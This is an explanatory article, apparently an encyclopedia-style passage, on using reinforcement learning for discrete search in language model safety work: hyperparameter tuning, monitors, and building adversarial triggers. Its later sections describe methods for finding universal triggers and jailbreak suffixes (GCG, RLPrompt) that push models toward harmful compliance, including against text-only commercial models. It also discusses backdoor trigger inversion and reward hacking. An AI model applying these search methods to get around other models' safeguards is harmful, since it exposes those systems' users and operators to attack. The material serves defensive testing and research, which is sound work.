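# Reinforcement learning for searching discrete token sequences and tuning parameters in language model safety work

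## What does reinforcement learning do when every choice is discrete?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. It is best known for training game-playing programs and language models, which write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. People who work on language model safety also use it to search when the options are discrete, meaning separate items with nothing in between.

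Three discrete choices recur in safety work. An engineer training a model picks its hyperparameters, the settings that are fixed from outside the training, such as the learning rate or a penalty weight. A learning rate could in principle take any value, but engineers usually choose from a short list, so the choice is discrete in practice. A tester looks for an adversarial trigger, a token sequence that changes a model's behaviour when added to an input. Defenders do a similar search, called trigger inversion, when they try to reconstruct a trigger that an attacker planted in a model. A monitor, a program that checks another model's outputs, accepts each output, rejects it or escalates it to a human or a stronger model.

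### States, actions and returns

*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formal model, the Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a new state. The probability of each new state depends only on s and a. The policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each available action in the current state, and is usually a neural network. An episode is one complete run of choices, from a starting state until the agent starts again. The action space is discrete when the actions form a finite set, such as the tokens of a vocabulary.

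The agent aims for a high return, the sum of the rewards over the rest of the episode:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. When γ = 1, a natural choice for short episodes, the return is the unweighted sum of the rewards.

The simplest problems have one step. In the bandit problem, a gambler repeatedly chooses a slot machine, pulls its lever and sees the payout, and no pull affects the next. If a coloured light hints before each pull at which machine will pay, the problem becomes a contextual bandit. The best action now depends on the state, which here is the light, but the action still doesn't affect the next state. In a sequential problem, actions also affect later states. A chess move determines the position from which the next move is made, and a win forty moves later doesn't show which of those moves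 were responsible.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (Zhu, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) treats writing text as a sequential problem in which the state is the tokens so far and the action is the next token. Each action appends its token to the sequence, so the transition to the next state involves no chance, which simplifies the problem. An episode covers one complete sequence, and the reward traditionally arrives only at the end. If that reward is also zero except on success, it is called sparse, whereas a dense reward gives graded feedback at every step.

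In the same terms, the three safety tasks look like this:

| | Choosing hyperparameters | Constructing triggers | Deciding in a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The settings tried so far and their scores | The tokens chosen so far, with the input they will join | The output under review and its context |
| Action | The next setting to try | The next token | Accept, reject or escalate |
| Reward | The score of the model trained with that setting, perhaps minus the cost of the run | A score for how far the finished trigger changed the model's behaviour | Credit for a correct verdict, minus the costs of errors and of human review |
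| Episode | One tuning campaign, until the budget runs out | One complete trigger | One output, or a stream of outputs that share a review budget |
| Number of options | About a thousand settings | About 30,000ᵏ sequences of k tokens | Three verdicts |

Designers can partly choose whether a task is a bandit problem or a sequential one. A monitor that treats every output separately is solving a contextual bandit problem. If it is limited to fifty human reviews a day, each escalation leaves fewer for later outputs, which makes the problem sequential. Tuning can also take either form. Testing a thousand settings in separate training runs is a bandit problem with a thousand arms, while changing the learning rate during a run is sequential because each change alters the model that the agent's next choice will act on. The monitor also has the problem of selective feedback. It learns whether a verdict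 was right only if someone reviews the output, so a harmful output that it accepts may never be discovered.

The last row of the table covers search spaces of very different sizes. Ten values for each of three hyperparameters make a thousand settings. For triggers of k tokens, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, put the number of candidates at about 30,000ᵏ, which is 900 million pairs, 27 trillion triples or 2.4 × 10²² sequences of five tokens. A computer that tested a million five-token sequences every second would need roughly 770 million years to test them all. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, give more than 50,000 tokens as a common vocabulary size. With 50,000 tokens, there are about thirteen times as many five-token sequences.

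A larger space can be easier to search than a smaller one, because problems differ so much in how much work each trial takes. Testing one hyperparameter setting means training a model, which can take days, while testing one trigger takes a few queries to the target model (the model under test or attack). A monitor has only three options, but the right one depends on the output.

### Why a token cannot be nudged

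An attacker rarely needs reinforcement learning to fool an image classifier, because pixel brightness can change by small amounts, such as from 0.50 to 0.51. The gradient, a list of slopes with one for each input number, shows whether to raise or lower each number to increase the attacker's score. The attacker makes a small change in that direction and repeats this until the classifier mislabels the image.

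Tokens can't be adjusted in small steps. Software stores each token as its position in the vocabulary list, but tokens 4,017 and 4,018 may be unrelated, and there is no token between them. The model converts each token into an embedding, a vector of real numbers, and the gradient with respect to that vector is well defined. But a small step along the gradient almost always ends at a vector that belongs to no token, and rounding to the nearest token's embedding can lose the improvement.

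Gradients can still help identify which tokens are worth trying when the input is discrete, so Li and colleagues' conclusion that discrete input rules out the gradient-based search used in many defences for image models is a little too strong if taken literally. One earlier defence in their survey relaxes the choice of a token into a weighted blend of the whole vocabulary, and another searches the embedding space directly. Both then have to convert their results back to real tokens.

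Reinforcement learning computes a gradient with respect to the parameters of the agent's policy. Each token is discrete, but the probability of choosing it is continuous and varies smoothly with those parameters. The agent samples tokens, sends the finished sequence to the target model, and receives a reward from a judge, which may be a classifier, a similarity measure or a language model that scores the outcome. It then adjusts its parameters to make the choices it made more or less likely, depending on the reward. This doesn't require a gradient through the token, the target model or the judge, so the target can be a closed commercial system. Srivastava and Aggarwal describe the same approach in language model training, where the usual gradient estimates use the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens.

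The agent gets less information from a reward than it would from a gradient, because a reward is one number per attempt, while a gradient gives a slope for every input number.

### Turning a reward into an update

The oldest of the rules in common use is REINFORCE, from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. After each trial it changes the policy's parameters θ (theta) by

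Δθ = α (r − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

Here α (alpha) is the learning rate, r is the reward, and b is a baseline, typically a running average of past rewards. The last term, ∇ log π(a | s), is the direction to move the parameters to make the chosen action more probable. The update moves them in that direction if the reward is above the baseline and in the opposite direction if it is below.

Expected reward is the sum, over all actions, of π(a | s) times the reward r for a. Only the probabilities depend on θ, so the gradient of the sum is the sum of r∇π. Because ∇π equals π∇ log π, that sum is the average of r∇ log π over actions drawn from the policy, which the agent can estimate by acting. Subtracting a baseline b from the reward does not change this average, because the probabilities add up to 1 and their gradients therefore add up to 0. Williams proved that with a common learning rate α, the average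 step is exactly α times the true gradient, provided that b does not depend on the action just taken. A good baseline makes individual steps vary less.

One update worked by hand gives a feel for the size of a step. Let the policy store a single preference number h for each of three actions, and turn preferences into probabilities with the softmax function: raise e to each preference, then divide by the total. All preferences start at 0, so every action has probability 1/3. The agent happens to pick action 1 and earns a reward of 1, against a baseline of 0.5, with a learning rate of 1. For softmax preferences the gradient term comes to 1 − π for the chosen action and −π for each of the others, so

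h₁ = 0 + 1 × (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 1/3) ≈ 0.333

h₂ = h₃ = 0 − 1 × (1 − 0.5) × 1/3 ≈ −0.167

The exponentials are about 1.396, 0.846 and 0.846, and dividing each by their total gives probabilities of about 0.45, 0.27 and 0.27. If action 1 had earned 0 instead, its probability would have dropped to about 0.23 and the other two would have risen to about 0.38 each, although the agent had tried neither. In a vocabulary of 30,000 equally likely tokens, the original reward raises the chosen token's probability much less, from 1 in 30,000 to about 1 in 18,000.

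For an episode of k choices with one reward at the end, Williams adds up the k gradient terms and multiplies the sum by the same r − b. Every token in a successful trigger, including the useless ones, therefore gets equal credit. Useless tokens also appear in failed triggers, so their undeserved credit averages out, but only after many samples.

Q-learning goes about it differently. It learns what each action is worth and lets the policy follow from that. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, describe it as a successive improvement of estimates of how good particular actions are in particular states. The estimate Q(s, a) stands for the return that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step the agent revises it:

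Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The new state is s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The bracket is the difference between the old estimate and a new one based on the reward just received and the state reached. Suppose the old estimate is 0.2, the action earns no immediate reward, and the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 0.8. With α = 0.5 and γ = 1, the estimate rises to 0.2 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.5. Over many episodes, these updates carry a reward at the end of a sequence back to the choices that led to it.

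Watkins and Dayan proved that Q-learning's estimates converge to the true optimal values if the agent keeps sampling every action in every state and stores a separate value for each state-action pair. A monitor with three verdicts and a few dozen types of case could meet these conditions, but a search for five-token triggers has 8.1 × 10¹⁷ states with four tokens alone, which is too many to sample or store. A neural network can replace the table of values, but convergence is then no longer guaranteed. Srivastava and Aggarwal describe value-based methods such as Q-learning as sample-efficient but often weak in high-dimensional action spaces. Policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE adjust the policy directly, and most work on language models uses two of their descendants.

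The first is proximal policy optimization, PPO. Plain policy-gradient methods take one step per batch of samples and then need fresh data. Several steps on one batch would save queries, but as Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, report, this often changes the policy so much in one go that it ruins it. They therefore track, for each sampled action, the ratio

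ρ = π′(a | s) / π(a | s)

between its probability under the updated policy π′ and under the policy π that collected the sample. PPO then maximizes the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where A is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action was than the policy's average in that state. The clip function cuts ρ off at the edges of a narrow band, and Schulman and colleagues suggest ε = 0.2. An action with a positive advantage and an old probability of 1/3 thus gains nothing more once its new probability passes 0.40. The minimum covers the case in which an update has gone astray. If a bad action has become more likely, the unclipped term is the smaller of the two, so the full penalty stays in force and pushes the probability back down.

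*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an approximation, one that takes little compute, to a trust region, which is a formal limit on how far one update may move the policy. Clipping does nothing at the first step on a batch, where ρ is exactly 1, so a learning rate as large as the one in the worked example would move the probability from 0.33 to 0.45, past the edge of the band. PPO therefore still needs small steps. With small steps, clipping makes a large difference. On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without any limit, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1. Those tasks had continuous actions, so they test the stability of the update more than its use in discrete search.

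To estimate A, PPO normally trains a second network, the value function. For a language model that is typically another model of similar size, and since only the last token usually receives a score, it is hard to make its estimates accurate for every token in between. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) removed the second network and introduced group relative policy optimization, GRPO. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, the judge scores each one, and answer i gets the advantage

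Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / std

where rᵢ is its reward and "mean" and "std" are the average and the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. When the judge scores only finished answers, every token of an answer shares that answer's advantage. PPO's clipping stays in place. If one trigger out of four succeeds, with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the success gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure −0.58.

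If all four fail, every reward equals the mean and the agent learns nothing from the group. The formula would then divide zero by zero, so *OR Else* (2026) gives a version with a small constant in the denominator. When success is rare, every answer fails in most groups, at least early in the search. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives more weight to prompts whose answers nearly all score alike, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. With 64 answers per prompt, the number used in *DeepSeekMath*, a lone success gets an advantage of about 7.9, while each of 32 successes gets exactly 1. Some researchers propose dropping the division. This removes the extra weight, but a rare success on a hard prompt then counts for less, and in trigger search that success may be the only useful signal.

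In *DeepSeekMath*, both PPO and GRPO also penalize the policy for drifting from a reference model, usually the model that training started from. The penalty is intended to limit over-optimization of the judge. This is a form of reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure.

### What the agent has to beat

Reinforcement learning is worth its added complexity only if it has an advantage over simpler search methods. Random search draws candidates independently from a fixed distribution, scores them and keeps the best. Greedy search builds a solution piece by piece, each time adding the piece that raises the score most. Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates and replaces the low-scoring ones with randomly altered or recombined copies of the high-scoring ones. Gradient-guided token substitution uses the target model's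 gradient at each token's embedding to shortlist replacements, then runs the model on the shortlist and keeps the one that improves the score most.

Random search and greedy search are serious competitors to reinforcement learning. On a grid of a thousand hyperparameter settings, sixty random draws have about a 95% chance of hitting at least one of the best fifty. Random search is unlikely to find a five-token trigger unless working triggers are common, but greedy search is surprisingly effective in a space this large. A version that keeps the twenty best sequences at each length and extends each of them by every possible token needs about 2.4 million evaluations to reach length five, compared with 2.4 × 10²² to test every sequence. Li and colleagues base their trigger inversion on this type of search. Greedy search fails when tokens work only in combination, because no first token then scores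 better than the others. A reinforcement learning agent with a sparse reward fails for the same reason.

Gradient-guided substitution uses much more information per trial than any method that uses only scores, but it requires access to the target model's internals. The other three alternatives to reinforcement learning need no more access than it does, so they are the natural comparison when only scores are available.

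Reinforcement learning has the advantage of producing a reusable policy. In their basic forms, simpler search methods find one good candidate for one problem and have to start over for a new prompt or target model. A trained policy can propose a trigger for an unseen prompt in a single pass, so the compute used in training is spread over every later use. When the task is monitoring, no single verdict is right for every output, so the simpler methods have to search over the settings of a fixed rule instead, such as the suspicion score above which an output goes to a human. A fair comparison therefore counts the queries used to train the policy and tests the policy on cases it did not see in training.

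## Can reinforcement learning tune hyperparameters better than simpler search?

Engineers who automate tuning commonly use random search, evolutionary search or Bayesian optimization. In Bayesian optimization, a program fits a statistical model to the settings tried so far. The model predicts a score for every untried setting and estimates how uncertain that prediction is, and a fixed formula combines the two to choose the next trial. Reinforcement learning replaces the fixed formula with a policy trained on earlier tuning problems. There is little published evidence that this works better, and hardly any of it comes from safety work.

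### Practising on fifty datasets

In *Hyp-RL*, Jomaa, Grabocka and Schmidt-Thieme (2019) trained such a policy to tune small neural networks. They used 50 classification datasets from the public UCI repository and a grid of eight hyperparameters, such as the optimizer, the number of training epochs and the dropout rate. Each hyperparameter had two or three values, which gave 2,916 settings in total. They trained a network with every setting on every dataset and stored the validation results, so the agent could practise by looking up results instead of training a network for each trial.

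Each episode starts with a randomly drawn dataset, described to the agent by 16 summary numbers such as size and skewness. The agent's Q-learning network estimates the return from trying each of the 2,916 settings next. The agent usually picks the setting with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one. Its reward is the validation result. The setting and result are then added to the state, so the next choice can depend on the whole history. The episode ends when the agent reaches the trial limit or picks the same setting twice in a row. The repeat rule is meant to keep it exploring. The agent uses the same network for all the datasets, so what it learns on one can help on another.

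Jomaa and colleagues define the reward as minus the validation loss. Taken literally, this would make every extra trial lower the return, so the agent would do best to end the episode immediately by repeating a trial. In their experiments, total reward rose as episodes grew longer, so the agent presumably received a positive score such as accuracy. The return also sums the results of all trials, although an engineer uses only the best one. A risky trial that might reveal a better region of the grid is therefore worth less to the agent than to the engineer.

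Jomaa and colleagues tested the policy on datasets it had not seen. They compared it with random search and two versions of Bayesian optimization, which all start afresh on each dataset, and with F-MLP, which also learns from other datasets. They measured each method's average rank and its distance from the best setting in the grid, and reported the results as curves without exact figures. The policy consistently beat the three methods that start afresh, and was ahead from the first trial, when Bayesian optimization is still choosing at random. In the abstract, they claim that the policy outperforms the state of the art, but they describe it only as competitive with F-MLP, while using much less computing time per choice. Learning from other datasets therefore explains the policy's advantage at least as well as reinforcement learning does.

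*HyperQ-Opt* (Hasan, 2024) reviews this work and another Q-learning tuner, by Qi and Xu (2023). It reports no experiments of its own and no numerical results for either method, so it can't show whether Q-learning beats simpler search.

Qi and Xu's agent tunes one model on one dataset. The state is the current combination of hyperparameters, an action changes one of them, and the reward is the resulting change in accuracy. With no discounting, the rewards in an episode add up to the final accuracy minus the starting accuracy, so the agent gains nothing by moving to a bad combination and back. Changing one hyperparameter at a time keeps the list of actions short, but the agent has to start from scratch whenever the dataset changes. For one of their models, the grid has 3,840 combinations. Forty trials would visit about 1% of them and leave nearly all the Q-values at their arbitrary starting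 values.

### Designing networks and changing settings during a run

Zoph and Le (2016) used reinforcement learning for a larger discrete choice, the architecture of a neural network. Their controller, a recurrent network, generates a design as a sequence of choices, much as a language model generates tokens. A program then builds and trains that network, and the network's validation accuracy becomes the controller's reward. After the search, Zoph and Le took the design with the best validation result and trained it further.

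Jomaa and colleagues report that this controller and a similar one based on Q-learning produced networks with state-of-the-art accuracy on several image datasets. This doesn't show that the controllers were needed, because people first choose which layers and connections can be used, and random search over a good set of options might also find strong networks. Only a comparison with random search, using the same options and the same number of trained networks, can show whether the accuracy came from the controllers or from the choice of options.

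Reinforcement learning has a more natural role when a setting should change during a run. In dynamic algorithm configuration, the agent observes the state of the running algorithm and chooses a hyperparameter's value for the next stage. In *Automated Reinforcement Learning*, Refaei Afshar, Vanschoren and colleagues (2022) explain that the state also includes information about the problem, so the policy can learn different schedules for different problems. Grid search can't easily cover schedules, because ten possible values at each of five stages give 100,000 combinations. How well a learned schedule works on new problems depends strongly on which problems the agent was trained on.

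Simpler methods can also change settings during a run. Population-based training, a form of evolution, trains many copies of a model at once with different settings. At intervals, it replaces the weights and settings of weak copies with those of strong ones, then alters the settings slightly. Refaei Afshar and colleagues report that this method raised a game-playing agent's score on DeepMind Lab, a set of game-like 3D tasks, from 93% to 106% of the human level, and that Bayesian optimization raised the self-play win rate of the Go program AlphaGo from 50% to 66.5% during its development. Neither result comes from a comparison with a learned tuner, but both show that simpler search can substantially improve reinforcement learning agents.

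A learned schedule can differ from what a simple rule would produce. *Data Mixing Agent* (2025) describes an agent that adjusts the mixture of training data during a language model's continued pretraining. A version trained only on examples raised the share of mathematics data almost steadily from 45% to over 60%. After reinforcement learning, the agent used mostly the original data at first, raised the share of mathematics quickly in the middle of the run, and increased the share of original data again at the end. The agent was meant to improve the model's mathematics without losing general ability, and safety was not a goal.

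### Comparisons on equal budgets

Many recent studies use a language model as the tuner. The model reads a description of the task and the results so far, then proposes the next setting. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods on the training of a language model with about 50 million parameters. Each method ran with three random seeds, with 24 hours of GPU training time per run and five minutes per trial. Most methods chose values for the same 14 hyperparameters, while one agent could rewrite the training code instead. The score was the validation loss in bits per byte, where lower is better, and the default settings gave about 0.991.

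| Method | Best score (mean ± standard deviation) | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur, a hybrid, with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| TPE (Bayesian) | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Code-editing agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC (Bayesian) | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES (evolutionary) | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Random search | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
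| Agent limited to the 14 hyperparameters, with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

Random search did poorly mainly because more than half of its trials crashed. The limited agent hardly ever crashed, but it stayed close to the default and barely improved on it. Centaur uses CMA-ES to run the search and gives a language model 30% of the trials, along with the optimizer's internal state. Its lead with Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model of early 2026, is larger than the spread between seeds. With Qwen3.5-27B it scored 0.9763, which is not a clear improvement on TPE given three seeds. The code-editing agent improved with a stronger model, so newer models may have changed the ranking. None of the nine methods was a tuner trained by reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show whether one would have beaten TPE.

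Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026), in *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, found that a tuner's starting point can account for its apparent skill. They compared a language model adviser with classical search on eight small datasets, with five seeds each. After one trial, the adviser had 88.7% accuracy and random search had 83.7%, but the adviser's first trial was a fixed default setting that the program tested before it called the model. When random search started from the same default, the adviser's lead disappeared within five trials, and after twelve the adviser was 0.37 percentage points behind.

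Weak baselines can hide a tuning method's failure to beat simpler search. *LLM Agent for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2025) reports a 54% gain over settings chosen by human rules of thumb in a drone communication task, but does not compare against grid search or Bayesian optimization, on the grounds that the test lasted only a few rounds.

### When practice pays for itself

A learned tuner reduces the total number of trials only if it saves more on new tasks than it used in training. Hyp-RL's policy took only 24 GPU hours to train, but it learned from a table of 145,800 results, one for each setting on each dataset. If the policy saved twenty trials on every new dataset, it would take 7,290 new datasets to offset the whole table. The table is less of a drawback if it already exists or if each trial takes seconds. Learned tuning therefore suits an organization that tunes many similar models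 and can test settings quickly. It also suits settings that should change over time, where the alternative is to search over whole schedules. These advantages don't apply to a single expensive training run.

Smaller runs of the same kind can partly make up for this. Guo, Chawla and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLLMResearch*, trained language models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to choose settings for training runs larger than those they had practised on. The agent sees the best settings from smaller runs, reasons in text about how they should change with scale, and makes at most five proposals. Guo and colleagues also worked from a table of results, taken from over a million GPU hours of experiments on model architecture, pretraining hyperparameters, data mixtures, and GRPO training settings.

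The agent first learned to imitate written reasoning that ended at the best known setting, and then trained with GRPO. Its reward depended on the quality of all its proposals, which Guo and colleagues argue guards against overfitting to one lucky proposal. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model had an average regret of 0.247, where 0 is the best setting and 1 the worst. Imitation alone reduced this to 0.144, reinforcement learning alone to 0.190, and both together to 0.035. The trained agent also beat random search, three tuners trained on the same kind of data, and much larger language models that received only a prompt.

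The result from Guo and colleagues is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can help with tuning, though their method also needed imitation. Their "expensive" runs went up to 7 billion parameters or 20 billion tokens, far below the scale of a frontier model. They also estimate that their method would use 3.6 times less GPU time than starting from scratch on each of 30 tasks, but they extrapolated this from the few tasks they had.

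### Safety settings

Very few published studies, if any, use a reinforcement learning agent to choose hyperparameters for safety training. Researchers mostly use grid search. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) trained a model with each of the 108 combinations of six learning rates, three training lengths and six batch sizes, then scored each resulting model on how often it gave unsafe answers and how often it refused harmless requests.

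Penalty weights set how strongly training punishes unsafe answers. In *BSO* (2026), a manual sweep found the best balance at a weight of about 30. Smaller weights hardly improved safety, and weights of 40 or more made the model overcautious without making it safer. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) compares a fixed weight of 30 with one that training adjusted between 3 and 10. The model trained with the fixed weight was much safer but less helpful. The fixed weight was also at least three times as large, so the experiment can't separate the effect of fixing the weight from the effect of its size.

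The right weight also depends on the task. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that a wide range of weights improved a model's skill with little loss of safety when it was fine-tuned to write code, but that the range was narrow for mathematics. A policy trained on many tasks might learn to predict the range, but a simpler method may be enough. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026), for example, uses a fixed rule to adjust the balance during training. The rule keeps the model closer to its original behaviour when the predicted risk is high and lets it learn more freely from the new data when the risk is low.

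Steering adds a vector to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour, and the size of that vector, called the steering strength, has to be chosen. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes the usual way of choosing it as ad hoc. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) avoids the search by calculating the strength from the distance between the current activation and the average activations for accepted and refused requests. At least one paper, *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026), does apply reinforcement learning to steering interventions, using policy gradients.

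A classifier's threshold is even easier to tune, because changing it requires no retraining. An engineer can score a set of examples once and then calculate the results for any threshold. For one classifier in *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), a threshold of 0.48 gave 90% accuracy and caught 86% of harmful examples. Lowering it to 0.13 caught all of them, but accuracy fell to 70.5%. The choice between the two depends on how bad it is to miss a harmful example compared with flagging a harmless one, which a better search method can't determine.

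*Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) comes closest to automatically tuning a safety system. Abdulkadir used Optuna, a standard tuning package, to search 48 configurations made by combining four optional safety instructions with three filter modes. Optuna found configurations about as good as the best in the full grid. Abdulkadir puts the saving at roughly an order of magnitude, but this leaves out the final check of the top five configurations. With that check included, Optuna needed 1,470 test prompts and the grid needed 7,200, about five times as many.

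The score was a bigger problem, because the same classifier filtered the model's answers and judged the results. The filter replaced any answer the classifier rated harmful with a standard refusal, so the classifier should have found almost nothing to flag. Yet with the filter on, the measured success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) fell only from 98% to 90%. The classifier rates the prompt and answer together, so it probably kept flagging jailbreak prompts even when a refusal followed. If so, Optuna was largely optimizing a number that didn't measure harm.

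### Why the best score is too high

Even with a sound judge, picking the best of many noisy scores gives an inflated result. Suppose 100 settings all have a true score of 80, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 2. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best measured score will be about 85. If the engineer retrains with the winning setting and tests it on new data, she should expect 80. The error grows with more search, and the best of 1,000 such settings would score about 86.5.

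Noise also hides real improvements. If one of the 100 settings has a true score of 82, it gets the highest measured score only about 8% of the time. Q-learning has a related weakness, because its update takes the maximum of several uncertain estimates, which can make it overestimate the value of actions. Jomaa and colleagues saw this happen with their agent.

Rodrigues and colleagues found that their adviser's proposals improved the cross-validation score, which the search was optimizing, by 0.40 percentage points over the default. On test data that the search had not used, accuracy changed by −0.01 points.

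Repeating each trial with several seeds reduces the noise. With four runs per setting, the standard deviation of the average falls from 2 to 1. The best score in the example falls to about 82.5, and the setting with a true score of 82 scores highest about a third of the time. This takes 400 training runs, so repeating only the leading candidates is usually more efficient. New seeds don't help if a setting happens to suit the validation examples, because every run uses the same examples.

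A held-out set, which plays no part in the search, deals with that problem. *The Safety Operator* (2026) used held-out data to retest all sixteen candidate safety instructions that had seemed to improve on the original during training, with 95% confidence intervals for both attack success and refusals of harmless requests. The held-out set loses its value if engineers repeatedly use it to choose between candidates.

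It also matters how the score combines different goals. Abdulkadir's score gave 40% of the weight to each of two attack success rates and 10% each to harmful answers to benign prompts and to response time. With a weighted sum, a somewhat less safe system can still score higher if it is faster. He suggests that a real deployment should treat the goals separately. *TamperBench* (2026) does this from the attacker's side. For each pair of model and attack, it ran 40 Optuna trials to maximize the harmfulness of the answers, then selected a result subject to a separate requirement that the model stay capable. A defender can do the reverse by setting a limit on unsafe answers and choosing the most helpful model that meets it.

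Checking the chosen setting against the limit on unsafe answers also requires fresh data. Suppose 100 settings all produce unsafe answers 5% of the time, and an engineer tests each on its own sample of 200 prompts. The lowest measured rate will be about 1.6%, so a setting can easily pass a 2% limit by luck. To show with 95% confidence that the chosen setting's true rate is below 2%, she needs to test it on at least 149 new prompts and get no unsafe answers.

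## How does an agent build an adversarial trigger token by token?

A trigger that works on one sentence tells a tester little. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for universal triggers, short sequences that push a model towards a chosen output whatever input they join. They search for the trigger z that minimizes

average over inputs x of loss(y, f(z; x))

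where f is the target model, "z; x" is the trigger followed by the input, and y is the output the attacker wants. The loss is low when the model gives y a high probability. A reinforcement learning agent maximizes an average reward instead, but the problem is otherwise the same. Once someone has found a universal trigger, anyone can copy it and use it without further access to the model. It also reveals habits that the model applies to all inputs, which is why testers want to find triggers first.

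### From gradients to text alone

Wallace and colleagues start with a filler word repeated a few times and improve it one token at a time. At each position they compute the average gradient of the loss over a batch of inputs. If e is the embedding of the current token and e′ that of a possible replacement, the replacement changes the loss by roughly

(e′ − e) · gradient

Ranking the whole vocabulary with this estimate takes less computation than a single run of the model. The estimate assumes the loss changes linearly, which is often wrong over the distance between two tokens, so the search still has to test a shortlist of tokens on the model itself.

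Wallace and colleagues cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 46% by adding one word, to 29.1% with three words, and to 13% with ten. They also attacked models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. On pairs where the second sentence does follow, a single added word brought accuracy close to zero in three models, although the search had used the gradients of only two. On contradictory pairs, accuracy fell by only 8 to 19 points on average. They link the difference to biases in the training data, which the models had learned as shortcuts.

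*AutoPrompt* (2020) used nearly the same search to find tokens that make a language model more likely to give the correct label. In 2023, Zou and colleagues applied gradient-guided search to chat models with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) describes GCG as changing one token per round. The usual goal is a suffix that makes the model begin its reply to a harmful request with an agreeing phrase. Many triggers from gradient-guided search are gibberish. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) notes that simple heuristics detect them easily, and aims for natural-sounding triggers instead.

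None of these searches works directly on a model that returns only text. Against such a model, the searcher has only a judge's scores for whole attempts, and the same trigger can score differently on two tries because the model samples its replies. An attacker can avoid some of these problems by finding a trigger on an open model and hoping it transfers, as Wallace and colleagues' single-word triggers did.

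### A small layer on a frozen model

Much of the later work on text-only search builds on *RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a method for writing useful prompts. It trains a policy that picks the tokens of a prompt one by one and receives a reward when the prompt is complete.

The policy consists mostly of a small frozen language model with 82 million parameters, which turns the tokens chosen so far into a vector. A trainable layer with 3.1 million parameters adjusts the vector, and the frozen model's output stage converts the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. An output stage learned from scratch would need about 38 million parameters for this vocabulary, and it would start without any information about which tokens resemble each other.

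Deng and colleagues rewarded the policy for the gap between the probability of the correct label and that of the most likely wrong label, with extra weight for correct predictions. Rewarding only the probability of the correct label could have led the policy to a prompt that makes the model nearly certain of one class for any input. Such a prompt is a universal adversarial trigger, so an attacker would want the outcome they were trying to prevent. They also standardized the rewards for each input, as GRPO later did for each prompt. Without this step, training easily collapsed on a task where the model had to rewrite sentences in another style.

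On seven classification datasets, with 16 labelled examples per class, the agent's five-token prompts averaged 75.8% accuracy. Handwritten prompts averaged 68.6%, and GrIPS, which edits written prompts without gradients, averaged 69.4%. *AutoPrompt*, which uses gradients, averaged only 56.7%. Deng and colleagues attribute its low accuracy to unstable approximations. Access to gradients therefore doesn't guarantee a better search when there is little data.

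In a five-token run, the agent scored 192,000 prompts. On a two-class dataset, it tested each one on 32 examples, for a total of about 6 million queries. This took at most four hours on one GPU, but a commercial provider would charge for every query. The greedy search that keeps twenty sequences at each length would score about twelve times as many prompts. Black-Box Tuning, which also works without gradients, reached 74.7% with a limit of 8,000 evaluations, but it adjusts embedding vectors directly, which a text-only service doesn't allow.

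Most of the best prompts were gibberish, yet many worked on other models, especially when Deng and colleagues trained the agent on a small model and moved the prompt to a larger one. Restricting the agent to fluent prompts lowered the score for preserving a sentence's content from 72.1 to 52.4. If attack triggers behave the same way, a filter against improbable text would weaken attacks even when the attacker adapts to it.

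### How the reward reaches the first token

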